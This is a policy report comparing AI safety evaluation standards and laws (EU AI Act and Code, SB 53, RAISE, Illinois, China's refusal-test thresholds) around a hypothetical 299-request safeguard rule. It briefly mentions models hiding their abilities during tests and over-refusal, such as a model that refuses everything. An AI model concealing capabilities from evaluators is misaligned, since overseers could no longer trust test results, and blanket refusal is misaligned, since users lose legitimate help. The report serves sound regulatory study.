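# When government AI evaluation standards should override professional practice

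## Evaluation standards, professional practice and what it means to override it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. Developers evaluate their models before and after release, and some outside companies, non-profit groups and government institutes test them too. These practitioners have mostly decided for themselves which questions to put to a model, how hard to push it and which results should worry them. Professional practice is what competent developers and evaluators ordinarily do, whether or not it is written down.

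Governments increasingly want a say in how AI is evaluated. A government overrides professional practice when it legally requires a test, method or pass mark that differs from that practice. In November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety duties for companies that build the most advanced models, including a duty to allow independent evaluation. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that no draft law exists yet. A duty to allow evaluation still leaves the choice of method to the evaluator.

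Evaluation differs from auditing and risk assessment, though it is easily confused with both. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with standards, policies or procedures. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes risk assessment as identifying possible harms, their severity and likelihood, and what an organisation will accept, and evaluation as checking by experiment whether failures occur, how often and under which conditions. An evaluation can therefore produce a failure rate, but somebody still has to decide what rate is tolerable.

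### Testing a capability and testing a safeguard

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best, such as whether it can plan a cyberattack. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the developer's protections stop a user from getting that help. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, places the two at different stages of development. Testers look for the upper limit of a dangerous capability after the developer has trained the model to follow instructions but before adding guardrails. They may retrain the model, rewrite prompts and build scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools and work in steps. Safeguard tests take place after the guardrails are added and rely mainly on prompts. Developers have to repeat them when they retrain the model, give it a new tool or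 build it into a larger system.

If a model refuses to answer in a capability test, the tester learns nothing about what it can do and must find another way to ask. But in a safeguard test, a refusal is the result the developer hopes for.

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and extra computing to bring out a model's full ability. An evaluation without it can badly misjudge a model, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guidance treats elicitation as an experiment. It says evaluators should set aside a handful of test items for exploration, use a large share (typically 70 to 80%) to tune the prompts and settings, and leave the rest unseen until the final run. An evaluator who tunes on the final items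 measures how well the tuning fits those items.

If testers make little effort, both tests are likely to give a false pass, clearing a model that should fail. Poor prompts make a dangerous model look incapable, and a short list of easy requests makes weak safeguards look strong.

### What a standard can fix

A standard is a settled requirement or method for a task that many people repeat. An AI evaluation standard can specify what to test, which method to use, what counts as a pass, who does the testing and what they report. Few standards specify all of these, and a government can override professional practice on one without changing the others.

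"Test for cyber risk" is barely a standard, since it leaves open which skill counts and at what level. The method also involves many decisions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists the choice of items, the format of prompts, how testers query the model and how they score its answers. Its guidance also covers how many attempts the model gets and whether the final figure is an average or a worst case. Two honest testers can give the same model the same questions and report different numbers because one counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts works and the other averages the ten.

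Guidance often doesn't set a pass mark. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps for judging protections against misuse. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and justify the conclusion that the evidence and the plan are sufficient. None of these steps sets a numerical pass mark. The institute wants third parties to gather or review the evidence, but the developer still writes the requirement and argues that it has been met.

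Companies still do much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, observe that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. They distinguish three levels of access, from putting questions to the model with minimal information about it up to full inspection of its internals with comprehensive documentation. A rule that requires an independent tester without specifying the level of access may therefore change little, and access is the harder of the two to settle. On national-security matters, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run evaluations, because the tests require very sensitive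 knowledge.

Reporting rules determine whether anyone else can check an evaluation's result. Evaluators can keep full logs, name the exact model version and give the margin of error, or they can publish only a percentage. Full openness is risky when the test questions are dangerous. Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding hazardous test data and details of successful attacks, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

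### From habit to binding rule

A team that ran 50 requests last year and runs 50 again this year is following a habit that may be good but that nobody has had to defend.

A developer's own policy is more deliberate, though the company can rewrite it. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the non-profit evaluator METR. These policies typically name capability thresholds, such as real help with building a biological weapon, and the measures the company will take when a model reaches them.

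A voluntary consensus standard is developed through an open process by a private standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, and is not binding by itself. Government guidance is not binding either, although the body that issues it may be influential. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published draft practices for automated tests of language models. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but disclosed neither the document nor its metrics. Outsiders therefore could not compare it with anything.

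A legally binding rule can still specify little about how to evaluate a model. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as Tam explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The duty to publish a framework does not dictate how many requests a safeguard test should contain. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating the test itself, because it obliges providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar read this as a legal obligation without a stable technical meaning, which leaves providers to work out the definition. On that reading, the Act makes evaluation compulsory but leaves the method to professional practice. The law overrides that practice only when it requires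 a method or a pass mark that practitioners would not have chosen.

"Best practice" also differs from professional practice, since a guidance document may recommend things that few evaluators yet do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice that opened the draft for comment, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" and asks readers which of the listed practices already exist and which are still emerging. A government that made such a document compulsory could be overriding what most evaluators do, even if the document reflected the views of the best ones. AI evaluation is also not the only relevant profession. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that emerging AI safety practices are often out of line with established risk management frameworks, so a rule that seems intrusive to an AI developer may seem ordinary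 to a risk manager.

A standard acquires legal force by four main routes:

- By direct command, a legislature or regulator writes the test into a law or regulation, and everyone it covers must comply.
- Under a presumption of conformity, the law assumes that whoever follows a cited standard meets the legal requirement it supports, so a developer may depart from the standard but must then prove compliance some other way.
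- Through incorporation by reference, a regulation cites a private standard and so makes it binding.
- With a licence condition, an authority permits a developer to release or sell a model only if the model passes the test.

Presumption and incorporation usually make professional practice part of the law, because the text normally comes from a standards body. A government that wants to depart from that practice will more often need to issue a command, set a licence condition, or amend the private standard when adopting it.

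### Three kinds of override

A higher minimum keeps the profession's test but requires more requests, more attempts and fewer tolerated failures. The regulator and the developer agree on what the test should measure but disagree about how strict it should be. Evaluators can work out what failure rate a given test would detect, but they have no special authority on whether the public should accept one harmful answer in a hundred, which is the larger part of the dispute. The case for a higher minimum therefore depends on how bad the harm would be, weighed against the cost of the extra testing and the chance of stopping a model that should pass.

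A government that imposes a different method makes the factual claim that the profession's test measures the wrong thing or measures the right thing badly. Practitioners usually know more about this than the regulator, and a regulator's mistake affects everyone who has to follow the rule. For example, a rule might require the same prompt for every model to make comparisons fair. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a prompt that works poorly on a given model reveals little about what that model could do with a better one, so the rule might clear the models for which the prompt worked worst. However severe the harm at stake, the regulator still needs evidence that compares the two methods, ideally on the same models, and a plan for revising the rule. El Filali and Bedar attribute the restraint of existing laws to the fact that evaluation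 changes fast and depends on how each system works, which makes detailed rules fragile and soon outdated.

A ban on an existing practice restricts developers more than a higher minimum or a required new method. A developer can meet a higher minimum by doing more of the same, and can run a new method beside its old one, but a ban gives it no comparable way to keep its existing practice. To justify a ban, the government has to show that the practice does harm or corrupts results in nearly every case. Evidence that a better alternative exists supports only requiring the alternative. Tuning prompts on the same items that produce the final score would be a reasonable practice to ban, because the network's guidance already counts it among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Banning developers from testing their own models would be a poor choice, because it would remove the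 testers who know the model best and can fix a fault before release.

Setting a minimum test size can also change the method. A minimum of 50,000 requests, for example, would rule out human experts as graders and force everyone to use automated scoring, which has its own weaknesses. A regulator that sets such a minimum should justify both the size and the change of method.

### The example rule

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose a developer tests a new model's safeguards with 50 misuse requests of its own choosing, as is usual in its field. A regulator proposes a binding standard of 299 requests, drawn from a hidden government set, with no failures allowed. A failure is an answer that gives help the safeguards should have blocked. No government has proposed this standard, which is called "the example rule" throughout this report.

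The rule overrides professional practice in two ways. It raises the minimum from 50 requests without a failure to 299, and it changes the method by taking the requests from a hidden government set. The higher number has a statistical basis, since 299 clean results on randomly drawn requests support 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A regulator could adopt either change without the other, by requiring 299 requests but letting the developer write them, or by drawing only 50 from the hidden set. A critic might likewise accept one change and reject the other. The rule does not ban anything, since the developer may still run its own 50 requests as well.

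The hidden set in the example rule has a real counterpart in NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data (Defense One, 2026). Its first tasks concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it is a precedent for concealing the questions but for little else in the rule. Concealment is meant to prevent data contamination, where a model scores better than it should because it has trained on the test questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* gives the same rationale. But a developer that cannot see the requests cannot easily show that one of them was harmless, and under a rule that allows no failures, a single marking error holds back the model.

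International guidance does not settle the matter because the network's document excludes safeguard testing, including automated refusal tests. The old practice and the new rule may also miss the same weakness. Business Standard reported that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A user who reframes a request over several turns may get an answer that a direct question would not. If all 299 requests are single questions, the example rule measures refusal of single questions more precisely but still does not test whether reframing works.

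### The order of decisions

A regulator considering the example rule should first compare existing standards and laws, because one of them may already require what the regulator wants. It must then decide whether 50 self-chosen requests fall short, and by how much. Governments have overruled auditors and doctors before, and those cases help to show what evidence is enough. The standard is worth writing only after these steps. It should cover the number of requests, the pass mark, the upkeep of the hidden set, and whether a developer may use another method that it can prove is at least as good.

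The next step is to identify a legal power to impose the rule, which may not exist. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the UK House of Commons, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in the UK's arrangements. Without access, nobody can test an unreleased model with 299 hidden requests. Where the power exists, a developer may still challenge the rule through judicial review, in which a court examines whether the regulator acted within its powers, followed the right procedure and gave adequate reasons. Those reasons have to come from the earlier steps, so the regulator needs to record them as it goes.

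## How industry standards and legal requirements for AI safety testing compare

Before proposing the example rule, a regulator has to check whether an existing standard or law already requires 299 requests, a question set hidden from the developer, or anything close to either. Most do not. Industry standards cover how a company organises and documents its testing, and laws in the European Union and three American states require developers to evaluate their models or to publish how they do it. Hardly any of these texts set a result that a model must reach. The main exception is a Chinese text, and the EU's Code of Practice is a partial exception because it covers how evaluators should work and who they should be.

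### What industry and professional bodies ask for

Developers' own safety policies are the closest thing to a written record of professional practice. In May 2024 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise to assess severe risks and publish how they would manage them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compares these commitments with eight other frameworks. It finds that the two frameworks industry shaped most, the Seoul commitments (which 20 companies have signed) and a transparency framework that Anthropic recommended to legislators, demand the least. CSIS attributes this to companies wanting room to decide according to their own products and business models, which does not necessarily mean that they want less safety.

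A company's published policy doesn't show what it tests. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, graded seven companies in 2025. CSIS cites its finding that only three of them reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. That count may be low, since a company can test without reporting it, but it still makes it harder to call such testing standard professional practice. If the other four companies don't run these tests, a law requiring them would be new to most of the seven, even though the tests come from the industry's own policies.

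ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, dates from 2023 and applies to the organisation more than to any model. To be certified, a company must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how it will verify that they work, document the criteria and keep improving the process. An outside certifier checks that the company has such a process and follows it, but the company chooses the tests and the criteria. A developer that ran 50 misuse requests and one that ran 5,000 could therefore both be certified if they recorded why they thought the number was enough and reviewed the decision regularly. A separate series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, is closer to evaluators' daily work because it adapts established software testing methods to AI systems. It helps testers choose a technique but does not set the result that an advanced model should reach on a dangerous task.

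NIST's voluntary documents follow the same pattern. Under Measure 2.1 of its AI Risk Management Framework, as El Filali and Bedar describe it, an organisation documents its test sets, metrics and evaluation tools so that the people accountable for the system can rely on the record. The framework does not specify how much evaluation is enough. Published government evaluations might have provided an example, but the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the small federal centre that tests models has stopped publishing its research.

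The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists identifying best practices and supporting standards development among its core mandates. Its taxonomy of evaluations gives developers a shared vocabulary for what they test and when. The forum depends on the companies that would have to follow any stricter practice, so it can more easily record what they agree on than impose a test that one of them dislikes.

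The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and AIUC, an AI insurance and certification company, now offer a joint assessment. It pairs SOC 2, a long-established examination of a service company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a promising step but argues that a better method is not enough if the assessor lacks expertise or independence. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited assessors. The same argument has a long history in financial auditing, where professional standards on competence and independence took decades to develop.

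*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most developed proposal for ranking outside scrutiny. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole company, including models that only its own staff use, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

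Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI, meaning models no more than about a year behind the most capable. A law requiring level 1 would therefore extend the best current practice to all frontier AI. They propose level 2, which uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A law requiring it would go beyond current practice. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so no company could currently comply with a law requiring level 3.

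Two of the paper's other recommendations are relevant to the example rule. The first is that auditors should be able to define the metrics and criteria instead of validating an approach the company has already chosen, which is also the reasoning behind a hidden government question set. The second is that audit conclusions should lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, because a change to the model or its surrounding software can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. For example, the model on sale in May may differ from the one that passed 299 requests in March. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so their employers would compete in the market it describes, though the paper also acknowledges that much of what it recommends does not exist yet.

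### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four commitments:

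- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" carries out its own assessments of the same question.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

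The external assessor checks whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", which is narrower than checking whether the model is safe. Suppose a company intends its safeguards to block 90% of dangerous requests, and they do. The assessor could truthfully report that the controls operate as intended, even though one in ten dangerous requests would still succeed. The accord sets no performance level for the controls and leaves the companies to agree on standards and best practices at their own meetings. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also establishes no common auditor and specifies no single testing method.

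Desai adds that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. A firm might help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the largest risks and still issue a favourable report.

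The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to the White House statement carried by CNA (2026), each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. It will have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

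Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor will presumably apply, and the company writes those standards itself. An auditor in a strong position could use that month to press for better standards, but one that wants to keep the client may accept whatever the company produces in January.

Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI, have joined six countries in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security. They agreed to allow some independent testing and to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration.

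The White House accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops. A legislature that codified them would make an industry promise compulsory, but it would still have to supply most of what a testing standard needs.

### What the laws require

#### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations and any smaller model that the European AI Office designates. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The evaluations must follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art and include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", which means deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. CSIS observes that the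 Act does not require an outside evaluator, so providers may do all of this themselves.

"State of the art" is vague but has some force, because it ties the duty to what the best evaluators can do, which may be well ahead of ordinary practice. A developer that runs 50 requests because everyone else does could fall short of Article 55 if leading evaluators had moved on to better methods. But the state of the art at a given moment is hard to prove when evaluators disagree about it.

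The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the detail missing from the EU AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes it as voluntary guidance on how providers can comply with the Act. It fills this role until harmonised standards exist. In its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", and an appendix explains what this involves. Evaluations should be reproducible and measure what they are meant to measure. Evaluators should elicit the model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could, and in a way that makes the model less likely to hide them during the test. They also need suitable qualifications, time, computing power and access to the model.

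Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators. According to CSIS, a provider is exempt if it can show that its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or that it could not find adequate experts. Industry representatives objected that even with these exemptions, the requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

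A company can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but it remains subject to Article 55 and has to show compliance some other way. The Code therefore has more practical weight than its voluntary status suggests. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the wide discretion this arrangement leaves to providers, together with industry's part in setting standards, could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

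#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them. A framework must describe, among other things, the developer's approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and how the developer takes account of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the extent to which third parties took part.

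SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the practices they promise there become legal duties. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test each new model with 50 misuse requests. Before SB 53, the developer could run only 30 without legal consequences. Now running 30 would breach the law, while running 50 would satisfy this part of it even if 50 were too few. The law may also lead developers to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to breach than a precise one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, names the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

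SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies a role in verifying their claims. The argument for this general approach is that companies hold much of the technical expertise, and that lawmakers may lock in poor policies if they act before there is much evidence but may leave people exposed if they wait for it. On this view, the law is partly a way to find out what a good testing standard would contain.

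New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to SB 53. Both cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only three models exceeded that training threshold in May 2026, according to estimates that CSIS took from the research group Epoch AI. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that, at 10²⁵ operations.

Legislators in New York and California tried to require outside evaluators but dropped the requirement. According to CSIS, it appeared in the first version of New York's RAISE Act, met fierce opposition and was gone from the text the governor signed. California's legislature added it to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it from the final bill. Developers in both states need only disclose whether they used a third party. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, the only one of the three state laws that changes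 who does the testing. SB 315 requires developers to have an outside evaluation and also places obligations on the evaluators.

#### China

China has mandatory national standards (numbered GB) and recommended ones (numbered GB/T). The mandatory AI standard that took effect in September 2025, GB 45438, covers labels on AI-generated content and contains no safety test. The testing requirements come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654, followed in 2025. It has more force than the word "recommended" suggests, because companies must register with the authorities and go through a security assessment benchmarked against these requirements to offer a generative AI service to the public in China.

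The 2024 document sets numerical thresholds for testing, which Western laws lack. The provider must build a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and test it on at least 300 of them, chosen at random. The model must refuse at least 95%. The provider must also build a bank of 500 questions that the model should answer and test it on 300 of them. The model may refuse no more than 5%. A third test uses at least 1,000 questions sampled from a bank of 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

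The sample of 300 is almost the same size as the 299 in the example rule, but the Chinese pass mark is much lower. A Chinese provider can still pass if its model fails to refuse 15 dangerous questions, whereas a single failure stops the model under the example rule. The Chinese document also includes a test of questions that the model should answer, which the example rule lacks. A model that refused everything could therefore pass the example rule but would fail the Chinese test.

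The Chinese requirements, however, are a limited precedent for testing dangerous capabilities. Their list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. The questions mostly concern what a public chatbot may say, not what a model could do for an expert attacker who had removed its safeguards. Although the test has a fixed size and pass mark, the provider writes the question banks, so the test keeps the weakness that the example rule's hidden set is supposed to remove.

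### The standards side by side

The first three columns of the table cover voluntary standards and commitments, and the other three cover law and the codes and standards that support it.

| | Developers' policies | ISO/IEC 42001 | White House Accord | EU AI Act and Code | US state laws | China's generative AI requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Author** | Each company | International standards bodies | White House and six companies | EU legislators; independent experts for the Code | State legislatures | National standards committee |
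| **Object tested** | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | The company's management process | The company's controls on its models | Models with systemic risk | Catastrophic risks from the largest developers' models | Answers and refusals of public services |
| **Method** | Company's choice | Company's choice, documented | Not specified | State of the art; the Code adds detail on elicitation and rigour | Developer's choice, disclosed | Random samples from question banks |
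| **Pass mark** | Company's own thresholds | None | None | Provider's own risk tiers | Developer's own thresholds | 95% refusal on at least 300 questions, among others |
| **Independence of the tester** | Optional | Outside certifier checks the process | External auditor, independence undefined | Optional in the Act; required by the Code, with exceptions | Required in Illinois; disclosed in California and New York | Provider may test its own service |
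| **Publication** | Policy, usually | None required | None required | Summary, where needed | Framework, with redactions | Results go to the regulator |
| **Sanction** | None | Loss of the certificate | None | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In California, up to $1 million per violation | The service may not launch |
| **Speed of revision** | Whenever the company likes | Years | At the companies' meetings | New legislation for the Act; redrafting for the Code | New legislation; companies review frameworks yearly | National standard followed the 2024 text within about a year |

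The voluntary and legal columns differ most in their sanctions. They differ much less in method and pass mark, and the American states' requirements on both are nearly the same as the developers' own policies. China is the only place in the table where someone other than the developer has chosen the pass mark.

Industry standards are not always faster to revise than government ones. A company can change its own policy overnight, but an ISO standard takes years, and the Chinese committee moved faster than ISO does. A government worried that its test will go out of date can put the duty to test in the law and the numbers in a document that is easier to change, as the EU and China have both done.

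### Do the laws demand evaluation without defining it?

El Filali and Bedar extend their reading of Article 55 to argue that regulators in general deliberately leave evaluation under-specified. For the United States, they cite voluntary NIST documents and guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, which assesses whether evidence from an AI model is credible for a particular use and sets no fixed performance threshold. They also cite the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in education or the courts. Providers of these systems must run a quality management system, a requirement that implies repeatable evaluation but does not describe it. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

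The claim is right about the text of Article 55. It also holds for SB 53 and RAISE, which El Filali and Bedar do not discuss. These state laws define even less than Article 55 because they contain no external yardstick such as the state of the art. California requires a developer to say how it incorporates industry best practices, but a developer could apparently meet that requirement by explaining why it had adopted very few.

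SB 53 and the EU's Code both set numerical thresholds or deadlines, but neither specifies how many times an evaluator should try to break a model's safeguards. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The EU's Code has four reporting deadlines, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

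Statutes leave out detailed testing rules partly because the science is young, which is the reason CSIS gives for EU legislators leaving the details to a code. Politics also played a part. Legislators in New York and California wrote more demanding rules on outside evaluators, then removed them as industry opposed them. Regulators should therefore be careful about reading a statute's silence as a considered judgement that detailed testing rules are unwise, since sometimes those rules were in the bill and were lost in a vote or negotiation.

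The Code is an exception on method and choice of tester, but not on the pass mark. Its appendix rules out weak elicitation and describes roughly how strong elicitation has to be. Two evaluators could still disagree about whether a particular test met that description, but they would be applying the same standard. Providers set the pass mark themselves by defining tiers of risk and deciding which tier is acceptable, although they have to justify the choice to the AI Office.

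China's requirements contradict the claim, since they specify the sample size, sampling method and pass mark. They also show that a precise definition can be easy to meet, because a provider that writes easy questions will have little trouble reaching 95% refusal.

The claim is best limited to Western statutes, which require companies to carry out evaluations or to describe the ones they do, but let practitioners decide what those evaluations involve. The Code narrows that freedom for companies that sign it.

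### Which differences depart from practice

Most of what these laws require is already professional practice, and the laws add penalties for not following it. CSIS found four duties in all nine frameworks it compared: keeping a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. The leading developers had adopted versions of all four before any of the three states legislated. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, went well beyond professional practice. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and put duties on companies that supply computing power. The governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS concludes that the heaviest proposals failed and that the ones mirroring industry practice became law.

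CSIS also found that a small, largely overlapping group of companies, academics and civil society organisations contributed to the European and American rules between 2023 and 2025, which made the two sets of rules more alike. Agreement among the EU, California and the industry partly reflects this shared drafting process, so it is weaker evidence that a testing method is sound than three independent conclusions would be.

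A law that requires what the industry already does can still change a lot. It binds developers that promised tests but did not run them, and it stops others from dropping a test when a competitor is about to release a model. To justify such a law, the government needs evidence that some companies fall below a level that most competent ones accept. This is much easier to show than the case for a new method, and it does not require the government to know more about evaluation than the evaluators do.

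Illinois and the Code both require an outside evaluator, which departs from industry practice, at least as it stood when the rules were written. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments in early 2026 relied on public information and publicly available products. Where developers gave deeper access, they did so under individual contracts and could influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator published. A law that requires such an assessment also has to settle these terms.

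This departure is shrinking. If the six companies keep their December promises, each will have an external auditor by the start of 2027, and a law requiring one would match what the largest developers already do. The law would then override professional practice only by setting conditions that the accord omits, such as who counts as independent and what the auditor must examine. A regulator therefore has to date its account of professional practice, because an outside audit that would look drastic by the standards of 2025 may look routine by the middle of 2027.

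The European rules also differ from the American ones, and from much of the industry's own work, in the risks they cover. American state laws concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and loss of control over the model itself. The Code adds large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. Developers need different tests for these added risks, but the Code does not give them a method to follow. Methods for measuring manipulation across a society are less settled than those for testing whether a model can exploit a software flaw.

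China's sample sizes and pass marks override practice most directly, because they replace the developer's judgement about how much testing is enough. The example rule would do the same, but with a stricter pass mark and without letting the developer choose the questions. No Western law in the table already requires this. In California, a developer that published a plan to run 50 requests of its own, ran them and reported the outcome would meet SB 53's requirements for that test. In Illinois it would also need an outside evaluator, who might accept 50. In the EU, a signatory to the Code would have to defend the 50 requests as state of the art, and could fail if they were much weaker than a realistic attacker's. Even then, it would not be obliged to run 299. The regulator would be adding that number, the hidden set and the zero-failure pass mark itself, and would have to justify each of them.

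## Deciding whether professional practice falls short

No Western law or industry standard requires 299 requests, so a regulator that wants the example rule must show that 50 are too few. Courts have faced a similar problem for almost a century in negligence cases, when defendants argue that they took the same care as everyone else in their trade. Courts have rejected this defense more readily from tugboat owners than from doctors. Their reasons are more useful to a regulator than their rules, because courts decide who pays for an accident that has already happened, while a regulator writes a rule for models that developers have not yet released and need not prove that any developer was careless.

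### Custom in the courts

In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale rose off New Jersey and the last barge in each tow sank. The trial judge blamed the tugs for lacking working radios, which would have brought them a weather warning in time to take shelter. Judge Learned Hand (1932) upheld that finding in *The T. J. Hooper*, noting that a good radio was cheap, fairly reliable and obviously useful. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must have the last word on what care requires (reproduced in Whitney, *The T.J. Hooper*).

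Hand did not need to go that far. By his own account there was "no custom at all" about radios, since one company supplied them and the others left the matter to their crews. The court could therefore side with the careful company without condemning the whole trade. Later scholars have disputed even that account. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, reports that William Landes, Richard Posner and Richard Epstein went back to the case record and concluded that at least 90% of East Coast tugs had radios. Hand may have counted only the sets that owners supplied, while many crews brought their own. If the 90% figure is right, the best-known judgment against a lagging industry concerned two tugs that lagged behind the rest of their industry. A regulator could misjudge AI developers in the same way, so it should find out how many of them stop at 50 requests.

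Posner, a federal judge and scholar, thought an industry's custom deserved more respect when the likely victims are its customers. Customers who fear injury will leave or pay less, so market pressure determines how much care the industry takes. When the likely victims are strangers, who have no such influence, Posner accepted Hand's rule.

In *Rodi Yachts Incorporated v. National Marine Incorporated*, a barge broke loose from a dock on a Chicago canal and hit other people's property. Posner (1993) explained that, by custom, barge owners tie up the barge and dock operators inspect the ropes afterwards, and each may rely on the other. Custom therefore also divides up work, and a new rule can upset that division. A developer that has to pass 299 government requests might stop writing its own, assuming that the government is now taking care of testing.

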